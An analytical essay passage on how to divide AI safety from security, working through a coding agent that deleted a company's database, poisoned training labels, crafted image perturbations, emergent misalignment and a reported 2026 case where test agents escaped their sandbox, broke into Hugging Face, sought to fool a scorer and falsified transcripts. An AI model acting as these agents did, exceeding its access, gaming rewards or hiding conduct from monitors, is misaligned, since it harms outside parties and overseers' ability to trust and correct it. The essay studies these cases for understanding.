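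The next day, a Saturday, rental firms had no record of customers who arrived to collect cars. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day reconstructing bookings from payment histories and emails.

Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Railway recovered the data, as Tom's Hardware also reported. Crane wrote his post while he still feared the data was gone for good, so it overstates the loss. The two also disagree about the token. Crane says Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do, while Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed but admits that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious.

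Crane and Abdelwahab both discuss the case in terms of safety. Crane accuses the industry of marketing AI safety faster than it delivers it, and Abdelwahab writes that Railway has been thinking about "AI safety". The OECD files the case under both "Safety" and "Robustness & digital security" in its public monitor of AI incidents (*AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, 2026). The text on that page is AI-generated, so the labels may not reflect anyone's considered opinion.

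Dividing by intent makes the deletion a safety matter, since no person wanted it. The agent did choose to delete something, but whether an AI system's choices could count as intent is a separate question. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging copy. That reply is weak evidence of what produced the command, because a model can generate a plausible explanation afterward, but it is consistent with the rest of the account.

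Under the split by direction, the answer again depends on the boundary.

| Case | Boundary drawn around | Path of the harm | Split by direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike outage | CrowdStrike's software and servers | Outward | Safety |
| CrowdStrike outage | A customer's computer | Inward | Security |
| Deleted database | The coding agent | Outward | Safety |
| Deleted database | Railway's storage service | Inward | Security |
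| Deleted database | PocketOS and all its tools | Stays inside | No label |

Before the accident, Crane would probably have drawn the boundary as the last row does, since he had chosen the agent and given it access to his files. This case fits SEMA's cell for accidental harm from a system to itself. The rental firms were outside PocketOS, so the harm they suffered that Saturday is a safety matter under both rules.

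The agent behaved much as a burglar would. It found a credential that nobody had given it for the task, used it for something its owner never intended, and destroyed data. Railway's access controls couldn't distinguish the agent from a burglar because the request carried a valid token. The remedies are therefore ones a security engineer would recommend anyway, such as tokens that work only for one purpose. Railway now also delays every deletion by 48 hours so that customers can undo it. The delay helps against a confused agent or a tired employee, but it would help less against a malicious one who knew about it and acted while staff were away. Crane wants a confirmation step that an agent can't complete by itself, which would also stop a thief with a stolen token.

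### Planted and honest defects

Crane knew within minutes what had deleted his data, but defects that come from a model's training data can take much longer to explain. Suppose a clinic contributes scans to the hospital's tumour model, each with a small metal marker in one corner. By mistake, the clinic sends the results of each patient's first visit instead of the final diagnosis, so scans with early tumours enter the training data labelled as healthy. The model learns to treat the marker as a sign of health and misses tumours in the clinic's patients.

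If the clinic had sent the right results and somebody had altered the labels to discredit the model, this would be *data poisoning*, the deliberate corruption of training data. The scans, the wrong labels and the missed tumours could be identical in both cases. Tallam (2025) warns in *Security-First AI* that poisoned data may look harmless to human reviewers, and that tampering with a small part of the data can be enough to plant a hidden trigger.

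The split by intent can't classify these missed tumours until somebody finds out why the labels were wrong. A little probability shows how far the symptoms help:

odds of sabotage after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence if planted) / P(evidence if honest)

Suppose that 2% of such labelling faults are deliberate. The missed tumours are equally likely whether the fault was sabotage or an honest mistake, so the chance of sabotage is still 2%. Then investigators discover that one account changed all the labels in a single night. If this would happen in half of all sabotage cases but in only one honest case in fifty, it is 25 times as likely under sabotage (0.5/0.02). The odds of sabotage therefore rise from 2:98 to 50:98, a chance of about 34%. An honest mistake is still the more likely explanation, and the hospital may never find stronger evidence of sabotage.

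The split by direction does better here because investigators don't need to know anyone's motive. They only need to know where the labels came from, which records often show. In both stories, the bad labels entered the hospital's system from the clinic, so the corruption of the model is a security matter and the missed tumours are a safety matter. If the hospital's own staff made the mistake, it stays inside the boundary and only the missed tumours are classified. Definitions like Qi and colleagues' lose this advantage because they require a malicious outsider for security, so people who use them must also wait for the investigation.

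Motive still affects what the hospital should do next. After an honest mistake, it can correct the labels, retrain the model and check the clinic's other files. After sabotage, it has to suspect everything the person could reach, and its usual tests may not help. If one scan in a hundred has the metal marker, a test on 2,000 ordinary scans should include about twenty of them, enough to raise suspicion. But a saboteur can choose a trigger that no ordinary scan contains, and then testing more ordinary scans won't reveal it.

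Tallam concludes that developers should put security first, as the foundation for safety. This is reasonable for sabotage, because nobody can trust test results if an attacker has chosen what the tests will miss. The argument is weaker for accidental damage, because a hospital with excellent protection against intruders would still have accepted the clinic's files, which the clinic was supposed to send.

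### Ordinary damage and crafted changes to images

A classifier can also fail because its input image is damaged. The damage may be accidental, as when a patient moves and blurs the scan, or deliberate, as when somebody alters the pixels to produce a wrong answer. In 2019 Hendrycks and Dietterich published a way of measuring the effect of ordinary damage. They degraded photographs from ImageNet, a standard test collection, in 15 ways, including noise, blur, fog and heavy compression, at five levels of severity. Newer classifiers made fewer mistakes overall than AlexNet, a landmark model from 2012, but lost about as much accuracy when the images got worse. Those models are now old, so the scores don't describe current systems. The study also found that a defence which attackers had bypassed could still help against accidental damage, which leaves open how far each kind of protection helps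 with the other.

A simple classifier shows why random noise and a crafted change have different effects. Suppose it multiplies each pixel of a scan by a weight, either +w or −w, adds up the results, and reports a tumour if the total is high enough. Noise raises or lowers each of the n pixels by a small amount ε at random. Most of these changes cancel out, so the total typically moves by about εw√n. Someone who knows the weights can instead choose the direction for each pixel so that every change lowers the total, which then moves by εwn. A scan of 224 by 224 pixels has n = 50,176, and √n is 224. The crafted change therefore moves the total 224 times as far as typical noise, although each pixel still changes by only ε. Real classifiers are more complicated, but this is roughly why a change too faint to see can fool a classifier that handles grainy pictures well.

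A classifier that withstands every change of up to ε per pixel will also withstand noise of that size, because the noise is one of the changes an attacker could have chosen. Training a classifier on noisy images does not guarantee that it will withstand an attacker. Robustness to changes of up to ε also does not guarantee robustness to blur or fog, which can alter many pixels by far more than ε.

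Later experiments broadly fit this picture. Yin and colleagues reported in 2019 that training on crafted images made classifiers better at handling noise and blur but worse at handling fog and low contrast. In 2022 Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that such training could be a strong defence against ordinary damage overall if the crafted changes were a suitable size. Protection against attackers therefore carries over only partly to accidents, so a developer has to measure both.

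Under the split by intent, a missed tumour is a safety matter if dust on the scanner caused it and a security matter if somebody crafted the pattern. This distinction is easy in principle, but dust could, with very bad luck, produce exactly the same pixels. The split by direction gives no reason to treat the two scans differently, because each comes from outside, produces one wrong answer and leaves the model unchanged. Either both harmed the system or neither did. Qi and colleagues can call only the crafted scan a security failure because their definition of security also depends on malice.

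As with the one-in-a-million flaw, the engineer needs to know whether somebody searched for the input. The hospital should ask its supplier for two error rates, one on scans with ordinary blur and noise and one on scans that testers have altered to fool the model. It will probably need the first more often, because patients often move and blur their scans, while few people have a reason to tamper with a tumour scan, apart from insurance fraud.

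## Harm that nobody designed and no attacker caused

An AI agent that can't finish its task may try dozens of things, and some of them may hurt people its developers never had in mind. This emergent misbehaviour is harder to classify than a defect or an attack, because the harm can come from long and skilful effort even though no person wanted it. A defect such as dust on a scanner can cause a tumour model to make a mistake, but the dust doesn't adapt if the model still gets the answer right.

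Some of the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers bring about bad behaviour to study it. The rest comes from a break-in in July 2026, when agents OpenAI was testing got into the computers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

### Narrow training with broad effects

*Fine-tuning* means training a finished model further on a small set of examples, usually to make it better at a particular job. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025, and later in a journal, that fine-tuning a model on one narrow task can make it behave badly on unrelated questions, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*. For example, a coding assistant fine-tuned on programs with hidden flaws might not only write flawed programs, as expected, but also give cruel advice to a man who asks how to make peace with his sister, even though none of the examples involved families.

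Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, studied why the misbehaviour is broad but uneven, with a fine-tuned model answering some unrelated questions badly and others well. They first tried to remove the broad misbehaviour by changing the training. Training adjusts a model step by step to reduce its *training loss*, a measure of its errors on the examples. Several different models may fit the examples about equally well, and one of them might have learned only the narrow task. To look for such a model, they varied the learning schedule, which sets the size of the steps at each stage, for one narrow task. No strong run fitted the examples as well and also behaved better on other questions. The broad misbehaviour therefore probably doesn't depend on one particular training setup, although a search over schedules for a single task can't rule out a better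 solution elsewhere.

The researchers also found that the numbers the earlier models computed internally when reading a question, before any narrow training, could be used to predict how well or badly the fine-tuned model would answer it. Fine-tuning then shifted those numbers in fairly similar ways for the training examples and the unrelated questions. Narrow training seems to push the whole model in one direction, and where this does damage seems to depend partly on what the model was like beforehand. The researchers had set up these models to misbehave, so the results don't show how often the effect occurs in products.

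As with the clinic's wrong labels, the split by intent can't classify the cruel advice until someone finds out whether the flawed programs were a mistake or sabotage. Even proof of sabotage may not settle it. Suppose a saboteur wanted only flawed programs that he could later break into, and didn't know that the cruelty would be a side effect. The flawed programs would then be a security matter and the cruel advice a safety matter, although both came from the same few examples. The split by direction makes the cruel advice a safety matter whatever anyone intended.

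### When training rewards cheating

A model can learn bad behavior without anyone choosing bad examples for it. Anthropic reported in 2025 that emergent misalignment can also arise from reward hacking, or cheating for a high score. In *reinforcement learning*, a model tries a task and gets a reward for a good result, which makes it more likely to repeat what it did. If it cheats and nobody notices, training makes it more likely to cheat again.

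OpenAI gives two examples in its technical report on the Hugging Face break-in. In one, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it exactly, and received the reward. In the other, an agent had to publish a post on a practice social media site with a particular time stamp, but the site offered no way to set the time. The agent took control of the machine it was running on, changed the time there, and also received a reward.

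OpenAI looked for more cases by reviewing its models' *chains of thought*, the text a model writes while it works on a problem. Both sorts of behaviour had become more common during training that went into the main model behind the break-in. Most of the cheating was less serious, such as finding an answer on a public website. OpenAI points out that users often want clever shortcuts, which makes it hard to decide what to penalise during training.

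This counts as emergent misbehaviour, since OpenAI didn't design it and no attacker induced it. It isn't quite emergent misalignment in the sense of Betley and colleagues, because nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the agents became malicious in general. They did more of what training had rewarded, and eventually did it to another company.

### The test

OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures how well a model can attack software. In each task, an agent gets a program with a known flaw and has to prove that the flaw is enough to break in by retrieving a hidden piece of data, called a *flag*. OpenAI ran the test in a closed-off environment, or *sandbox*. To see what the models could do at their best, it switched off the filters that normally stop its customers from doing such work.

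The fullest account of the agents' conduct is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, was on contract to METR. The three outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts. OpenAI didn't pay them, but it gave them free use of its models and could remove confidential details from their text.

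According to them, the instructions made it clear that an agent should use only the specified flaw and would fail if it used any other method. The instructions did not mention attacking Hugging Face or anyone else outside the test. About 95% of the agents that took part in the break-in ran on an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work well with other agents. The rest ran without the usual safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI sells.

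### What the agents did

The trouble began two months earlier, in May, when an agent in training got stuck on a spreadsheet because it couldn't open the documents the task referred to. It tried to get internet access and failed. A few days later another agent, also missing a file, left a note in a shared service asking any agent that had the file to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, creating a message board that nobody at OpenAI had set up.

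In late June, agents taking the ExploitGym test gained control of that shared service and used it so heavily that it stopped working on 4 July. OpenAI investigated, took the service offline, made repairs and restarted its tests on 7 July. A day later there was a new message board, and agents were reaching the internet.

Between 11 and 13 July, the agents broke into Hugging Face. They ran their own commands on 41 of the computing units that process datasets, took credentials, and downloaded four private collections of code and some private data. In less than 13 hours, they went from having access to a single unit to having administrator-level access to several groups of computers. They also used an outside customer's workspace on a cloud service and an account at another company as staging posts. Hugging Face later recovered about 17,600 actions from this campaign, according to a technical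 timeline quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

Wijk and colleagues count roughly 1,200 agents on the message board and about 700 that joined the attack. The agents on the board exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. If there were at least 20,000, no more than about 6% reached the board and 3.5% attacked Hugging Face. The behaviour was therefore uncommon across the whole test, but of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack started, more than 90% took part.

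To illustrate the board's possible effect with invented numbers, suppose each of 20,000 agents has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way out of the sandbox by itself. The chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%, but without a shared board only two agents get out on average. With a shared board, every agent that reads about the first escape can get out the same way. A tester who watched 100 agents separately would have about a 1% chance of seeing an escape. Engineers would normally estimate an accident rate by averaging over isolated agents, but that average is a poor predictor of what a connected group will do.

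### What seems to have driven them

OpenAI blames a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents that drew them away from their goal.

The evidence on impossible tasks is strong. ExploitGym's creators unintentionally included some flaws that can't be used to break in. In OpenAI's own tests, no model had produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents work longer on hard tasks, which may explain some of the difference, since OpenAI found that agents with a larger reasoning allowance joined the board more often. Wijk and colleagues cite a higher estimate from ExploitGym's creators, that 30 to 40% of the tasks are impossible. A task that a model has properly solved can't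 be impossible, so both figures can be right only if some of the correct answers came from methods that the test didn't allow.

An agent with an impossible task could pass only by cheating. Within hours, the agents on the board had worked out how to produce the right flag for any task without breaking into anything. Because they had read a paper about ExploitGym, they expected an automated scorer to check their transcripts and fail any agent that had got the flag improperly. They then spent days looking for ways to fool this scorer, and hundreds of them broke into another company partly to learn about the check. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags.

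Wijk and colleagues counted the reasons that appeared in the chains of thought of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. Most of the chains contained several.

| Reason in the agent's chain of thought | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
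| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program that the agent was supposed to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The scorer was the main reason for about 60 of them, and solutions or earlier attempts were for about 30. OpenAI puts more weight on solutions and describes the agents as looking for answers to steal. The investigators' account is more convincing on this point because many of the agents had already concluded that their tasks had no solution. Still, the investigators write that the two motives were often hard to tell apart, and they didn't have time to check the counts in detail. Either way, none of the common reasons was to hurt Hugging Face.

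Some agents risked failing their own tasks, or crashed, in experiments whose results could only help others, so a wish to pass the test doesn't fully explain their behavior. OpenAI thinks this cooperation grew out of training in which it rewarded agents for working together through an official tool.

In the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues read, agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and one reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." This is evidence against the suggestion in Fortune (2026), at the end of July, that the agents may not have considered what they were doing to be cheating. One agent called the activity malicious and stayed out of it. Another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher for access to his data, and the agent that had proposed the plan dropped it. These objections rarely changed what the agents did. Between three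 and six agents considered alerting a human, and none tried.

Chains of thought are imperfect evidence because they may leave out part of what produced an action. The investigators also had far too much text to read themselves, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They found that these agents made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent in the transcript. In one case, the analysis failed to make clear that an agent had been deceptive when it submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent description. The investigators may therefore have judged the agents' motives too kindly.

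The agents also tampered with the records of what they had done, leaving false output in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All the cases the investigators found were small and obvious trials, which the agents seemed to intend for the imaginary scorer and not for people. OpenAI, however, reports that no such attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two statements may concern different records, but the discrepancy matters because developers rely on transcripts to find out whether a model is safe. In the earlier example of poisoned scans, a saboteur could choose what the hospital's tests would miss, whereas here the system under test was trying to do so itself.

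### The view from Hugging Face

On 16 July, before anyone had connected the break-in with OpenAI, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an intrusion by an "autonomous AI agent system" and called its operator the attacker. The company had closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, started replacing credentials, hired outside specialists and reported the matter to law enforcement. It didn't know which model the agents ran on, but guessed that it was either a jailbroken commercial model or an open model with no restrictions. Either way, the company assumed that a person wanted to get in, which made the break-in a security matter under both rules.

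OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible for the break-in, and told Hugging Face. From then on, no human was known to have wanted the break-in, so dividing by intent made it a safety matter, although nothing about Hugging Face's computers had changed. It was a security matter throughout if we divide by the direction of harm, because the harm came from outside.

Hugging Face got the wrong answer from the rule based on intent in the days when it most needed the right one. The mistake was almost unavoidable, because the logs of the attack would have looked much the same if a criminal had launched the agents. OpenAI expects that people will soon use groups of agents like these deliberately. A company that finds such a group in its network will have no quick way to tell whether anyone sent it.

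Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, which meant submitting large numbers of real attack commands. The providers' guardrails filtered requests by content and couldn't distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying it out, so they blocked the requests. Hugging Face then switched to an open model on its own machines.

Learning that nobody had meant any harm seems to have changed how people at Hugging Face talked about the intrusion. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's technical timeline, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Yet the timeline, which names OpenAI, still calls the events "attacker actions". Engineers apparently use "attacker" for whatever carries out an intrusion, whether or not it has a motive.

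Some of the private data the agents took belonged to Hugging Face's users. If those users count as outside the platform, the company also had a safety problem under the split by direction of harm, as a bank does when thieves use its stolen passwords against its customers.

### The view from OpenAI

On 17 July, OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI knew that the harm had gone from OpenAI to Hugging Face.

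If safety and security are divided by intent, everything the agents did is a safety matter for OpenAI, because no employee wanted it. If they are divided by the direction of harm, the answer depends on which of several possible boundaries OpenAI chooses.

| Boundary drawn around | Agents take over OpenAI's shared service | Agents break into Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| The agents | Safety | Safety |
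| OpenAI's research computers, without the agents | Security | Security, then safety |
| All of OpenAI | No label | Safety |
| Hugging Face | Nothing reaches it | Security |

In the second row, the agents are outsiders who attack the research computers and then go through them to reach Hugging Face. The staff who ran those computers probably saw it this way. In the third row, the takeover of the shared service happens entirely inside the company, so the rule doesn't cover it, even though it disabled the service and OpenAI later had to rebuild parts of its research infrastructure. The takeover belongs in SEMA's cell for accidental harm from a system to itself, like the deleted database at PocketOS.

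The sandbox shows why "safety" and "security" are so easily confused here. It keeps the system in, so under the split by direction it is a safety measure, like the containment building around a nuclear reactor. But security engineers usually build it, with the same tools they use to keep intruders out, and OpenAI describes its failure as a security matter.

OpenAI has labelled the event differently for different audiences and at different times. OpenAI (2026) published its first announcement on 21 July under the heading "Security" and called the event a "security incident". In late August, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) described the agents' actions as misaligned with the goals of their tasks. The company's technical report has one chapter of lessons for security and another for alignment. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, a news story about that report,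 the company concluded that alignment had failed as much as security had.

Both labels fit because the two chapters address different parts of the problem. The security chapter recommends several independent barriers so that no single flaw lets an agent out. The alignment chapter covers why the agents tried to get out, and deals with impossible tasks, persistence and rewards for cheating. A company that only strengthened its barriers would still be training agents to look for gaps in them, and one that only improved its training would have weak barriers around the next model that turned out badly.

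### An attack that was planned and a target that wasn't

It would be misleading to say that nobody designed the break-in without adding that OpenAI built a test whose whole purpose was to attack software, removed the filters that would have stopped the agents, and had trained the main model to persist and to cooperate. OpenAI didn't choose the target, however. Similarly, a firm that trains a guard dog to attack a man in a padded suit wants the dog to bite, but doesn't want it to jump the fence and bite a postman.

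Karanikas's condition is that intent must refer to the outcome. OpenAI meant the agents to attack the practice programs, which hurt nobody, and didn't mean them to attack Hugging Face. Under the split by intent, the break-in is therefore a safety matter, like the crash that follows when an engineer turns down a car's obstacle sensor. If a deliberate act were enough, launching an offensive test could make the break-in a security matter with OpenAI as the attacker, which no one involved has suggested.

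Krueger asked Bensinger a harder question, whether a result counts as intended if it was merely predictable. OpenAI had several warnings. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm about the agents' activity, and the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July, investigators found that agents had gained administrator-level control of the shared service. OpenAI restarted the tests two days later, after closing the routes it knew about. It says that the leaders responsible for incident response hadn't grasped the significance of the message board, and concedes that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

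After 5 July, it was fairly predictable that some agent would try to get out again. It was much less predictable that this would end in an attack on Hugging Face, although agents had already used other people's Hugging Face credentials in May. The slides by Lin and colleagues arrange causes on a scale from pure accident to pure attack. This case would probably fall near negligence, and so on the safety side. But the scale was made for causes such as poor maintenance, and it has no obvious place for a system that behaves like an attacker because its owner was careless. In such a case, the accident end of the scale describes the owner and the attack end describes the agents.

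### What a safety label leaves out

The papers by Lin and colleagues and by Qi and colleagues would both put the agents' conduct under safety. From OpenAI's position, this works.

It works less well for Hugging Face. Both papers define security by reference to malicious attackers. If the agents don't count as malicious, those definitions imply that the break-in to Hugging Face's computers was not a security failure, and Qi and colleagues' definitions would leave it in the same unlabelled cell as a power surge. Both papers are about protecting AI systems and protecting the world from them, and from that angle Hugging Face is part of the world that OpenAI's system harmed. They weren't written to classify incidents from the victim's side. But victims also need a word for what happened to them, and more victims of AI agents will be companies with security departments.

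One solution is to count the agents themselves as the adversary. Like an adversary and unlike bad weather, they worked to defeat protections, tried something else when a route was closed, and divided up the search among hundreds of participants. But it is doubtful whether they did this deliberately in the sense that the split by intent requires, and the answer depends on one's theory of intent in AI systems.

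This doubt matters little to the engineer. As with the one-in-a-million flaw, the danger comes from the search, though here no person intended what the search produced.

Unlike human adversaries, the agents have a developer who can change what they tend to do, which favours the safety label. After the break-in, OpenAI measured how often models attacked infrastructure outside their task during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with the instructions and software that customers get, which include directions to stay within bounds. Such directions would not have stopped the spies of GTG-1002. Hugging Face can't use this remedy, because it doesn't train or instruct the agents that reach its systems. It has to treat the problem as one of defence, while OpenAI can treat it as one of behaviour, so dividing by the direction of harm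 gives each company the label that matches what it can do.

OpenAI's hundredfold reduction comes from its own tests, which it ran after the fact and under conditions it chose. Even if the reduction carried over in full outside those tests, and if 700 agents would otherwise have attacked, seven would still do so. A few agents could be enough to cause a larger problem, since the message board that drew in about 1,200 agents started with a single request for help.

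## Whether the system's own aims can count as intent, and what else could be asked

The split by intent can't classify emergent misbehaviour until somebody decides whose intentions count. No person is known to have wanted the break-in at Hugging Face, but the agents worked hard to get in, and if software can intend things, the break-in wasn't an accident. People could reserve intent for humans, extend it to software, give such harm its own class, or classify harm by something other than intent.

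The car that runs red lights at junctions without cameras is a simpler case for comparing these answers. Suppose its makers rewarded it in training for arriving on time and penalised it for getting fined, and nobody wanted it to break the law. It then runs a red light at a junction with no camera and knocks over a cyclist.

### Reserving intent for people

Yale law professors Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* that today's AI agents don't have intentions in the way humans do. They see AI programs as technologies that some people use and that affect other people. On this view, nobody intended the cyclist's injury, so dividing by intent makes it a safety matter.

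Ayres and Balkin mainly argue that the law's reason for asking about intent doesn't apply to programs. The law looks into a person's actual state of mind chiefly to protect freedom. People who could go to prison for a remark they didn't know was frightening might stop speaking at all, so the US Supreme Court requires prosecutors to show that someone accused of making threats online understood that he was putting others in fear. A program has no such freedom to lose, and the threat of prosecution doesn't make it more cautious. Asking what a program intended could therefore shield the people behind it without protecting anyone's liberty. Ayres and Balkin would instead ask whether those people took reasonable care.

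Calling the car's habit an accident groups it with a cracked brake pipe, even though the habit, unlike a crack, is more common where there is no camera. "Accident" may also suggest that nobody is to blame, as Krueger feared.

The worry about blame has a good answer. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, define blame without mentioning intent. They compare what someone did, a, with something else he could have done, a′:

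blame = [P(harm after a) − P(harm after a′)] × (N − c) / N

Here c is the extra cost of a′, and N is a number larger than any possible cost. The larger N is, the less cost counts as an excuse. As an invented example, suppose that selling the car now carries a 30% chance of a serious crash and that three more months of testing would cut this to 10%. If the testing costs 2 and N is 10, the carmaker's blame is 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.16. The probabilities needn't be the ones the carmaker believed. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would judge a doctor who never read a drug's warnings by the odds he should have known. So an accident in this sense can carry a good deal of blame.

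The worry about the brake pipe is harder to answer. A city's engineers could know that the carmaker was careless and still not know whether the car will look for another unwatched junction once they put a camera on the side street.

Ayres and Balkin don't hold consistently to "accident" either. Where a legal rule requires intention, they would presume that AI programs intend the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of their actions. Tort law already treats someone who knew that an injury was substantially certain as if he had wanted it, and their presumption would go further. If the cyclist's fall was foreseeable, it would count as intended, and the split by intent would class it as a security problem. They proposed the presumption for lawsuits, so this isn't a contradiction, but their view supports the "accident" label less firmly than their title suggests. Gervais and Nay (2026), in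 *The Phantom Agent*, go further and propose factors for deciding when the law should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular purpose. They cite experiments in which AI agents persisted with goals and formed their own strategies, and they think the law can treat such conduct as intentional without making AI systems legal persons.

### Intent as a pattern in behaviour

Someone who thinks software can have intent needs a definition of intent that doesn't depend on what, if anything, the software feels. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's basic idea is that a person intends an outcome if he wouldn't have acted had his action made no difference to it. In one of their examples, Louis plants a bomb at the table where his cousin Rufus, who stands between him and an inheritance, is having lunch with Sibella. Louis wouldn't have planted the bomb if Rufus was going to die anyway, but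 he would have planted it even if it had no effect on Sibella. So he intended to kill Rufus but not Sibella.

This simple test fails if Louis wants them both dead. If Rufus's death were guaranteed, Louis would still want to kill Sibella, and vice versa, so by this test he intended neither death. The remedy is to guarantee several outcomes together and look for the smallest group that would make him leave the bomb at home.

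*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) builds on this definition and applies it to AI systems. In its version, an agent intends to cause an outcome by its action if some other action would be just as good for the agent, were that action guaranteed to cause the same outcome. The paper also corrects a flaw in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's full definition, under which an agent can intend something it has no power over. For example, a video app that earns credit for viewing time does best when a user falls asleep with the app running, and the older definition counts this as intended even though it is luck. Under the newer definition, an agent can intend only what it believes it can affect.

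To see how the definition works, suppose the car scores 10 points for arriving on time and loses 30 if a camera records an offence.

| What the car could do | Arrives | Recorded offence | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the side street and run the light (its choice) | On time | No | 10 |
| Take the main road and run the light | On time | Yes | −20 |
| Take the main road and wait | Late | No | 0 |

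An outcome is intended if

U(what the car did) ≤ U(some alternative, with the outcome guaranteed)

where U is the number of points. If we guarantee that the car arrives on time, waiting on the main road earns 10 points, as many as the side street, so the car intended to be on time. If we guarantee that no camera records an offence, running the main-road light also earns 10, so the car intended to avoid being recorded. If we guarantee that a cyclist falls, the alternatives still earn 0 and −20. The car didn't intend the fall.

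By this test, the car intended to evade the camera but not to hurt anyone. That seems a fair description. Most people would say roughly the same of a human driver who did this, and few would call him malicious.

### Whether aiming at something is enough for malice

Malice in the everyday sense involves wanting somebody to suffer, but dividing safety from security by intent requires only that someone meant the harm. A burglar may be sorry for the people he robs, but he means to take their jewellery, and that loss is the harm, so burglary is a security matter.

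The agents that broke into Hugging Face resemble the burglar more than the car. If their chains of thought are a fair guide, most wanted information about the scorer and thought Hugging Face's computers might hold it. Ward and colleagues also count the necessary steps towards a goal as intended, so a robot that sets out to fetch coffee also intends to get the beans, work the espresso machine and resist anyone who tries to switch it off first. By that standard, the agents intended to get into the computers, and unauthorised access is itself a harm. The split by intent therefore makes the break-in a security matter, as Hugging Face had initially assumed, while the cyclist's injury remains a safety matter.

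However, the result depends on the wording of the rule. The break-in fits "intentional unauthorized acts", the wording in one version of the IAEA's definition of nuclear security, much better than "malicious acts". The result also depends on how the definition of intent treats side effects. Ward and colleagues exclude them, even foreseen ones. Their example is Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money and knows that the fire will destroy Alice's car. Under their definition, he intends to get the money but not to destroy the car. Lawyers often use a wider notion, indirect intent, which includes almost certain side effects. If the carmaker's software predicted that the cyclist would almost certainly fall, the fall counts as intentional under this wider notion. Krueger's question to Bensinger about known but unwanted results therefore applies to machines as well as companies.

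A critic might say that this kind of intent is too easy to attribute. A thermostat turns the heating on, but leaves it off if somebody guarantees a warm room by lighting a fire, so it seems to intend warmth. Ward and colleagues accept that a test based on behaviour covers a very broad range of systems, but reply that the test is more appropriate the better a system can be modelled as a rational agent. A thermostat fits that model poorly because it does one thing in response to one reading, and won't shut the windows if the boiler breaks.

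The test does tell some systems apart. Researchers trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they put the coin directly in front of the agent, it ignored the coin and carried on to the end. It went there even though the coin was guaranteed, so the coin was not, by itself, its reason for going. An agent trained with coins in many different places did change course, so it had intended to get the coin. Observers can run this test without knowing how the system scores its options.

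The results are less clear for language models. Ward and colleagues had GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, translate French instructions for making an explosive. When they named the explosive and added that the user already knew how to make it, GPT-4 refused. Taken literally, the test shows that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives, since it stopped once the user supposedly knew how. But perhaps GPT-4 didn't recognise what the text was until the explosive was named, in which case it had no such intention. Or it may have recognised the text all along, and the added words only shifted the balance between being helpful and being harmless. Ward and colleagues don't settle which explanation is right. Interpreting even one translation takes this much care, so a company with an intruder on its network can't expect a quick answer about the intruder's intent.

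### A class of its own

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sorts risks into four areas without deciding whether an AI system is malicious in the human sense.

| Area | What happens | Main driver |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user deliberately gets the AI system to cause harm, against the developer's wishes | The user is an adversary |
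| Misalignment | The AI system knowingly causes harm, against the developer's wishes | The AI is an adversary |
| Mistakes | The AI system causes harm without realising it | The real world is complex |
| Structural risks | Many people, organisations or systems interact, and no single one is at fault | Incentives and culture |

The break-in at Hugging Face would come under misalignment, because agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task and went ahead anyway.

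Shah and colleagues chose these areas because each calls for different remedies. A developer can keep a malicious user away from a dangerous model or close the user's account. It can retrain a misaligned model and limit what the model can reach in case the retraining fails. Mistakes involve no adversary, so ordinary testing and safety engineering should work about as well as they do for human error.

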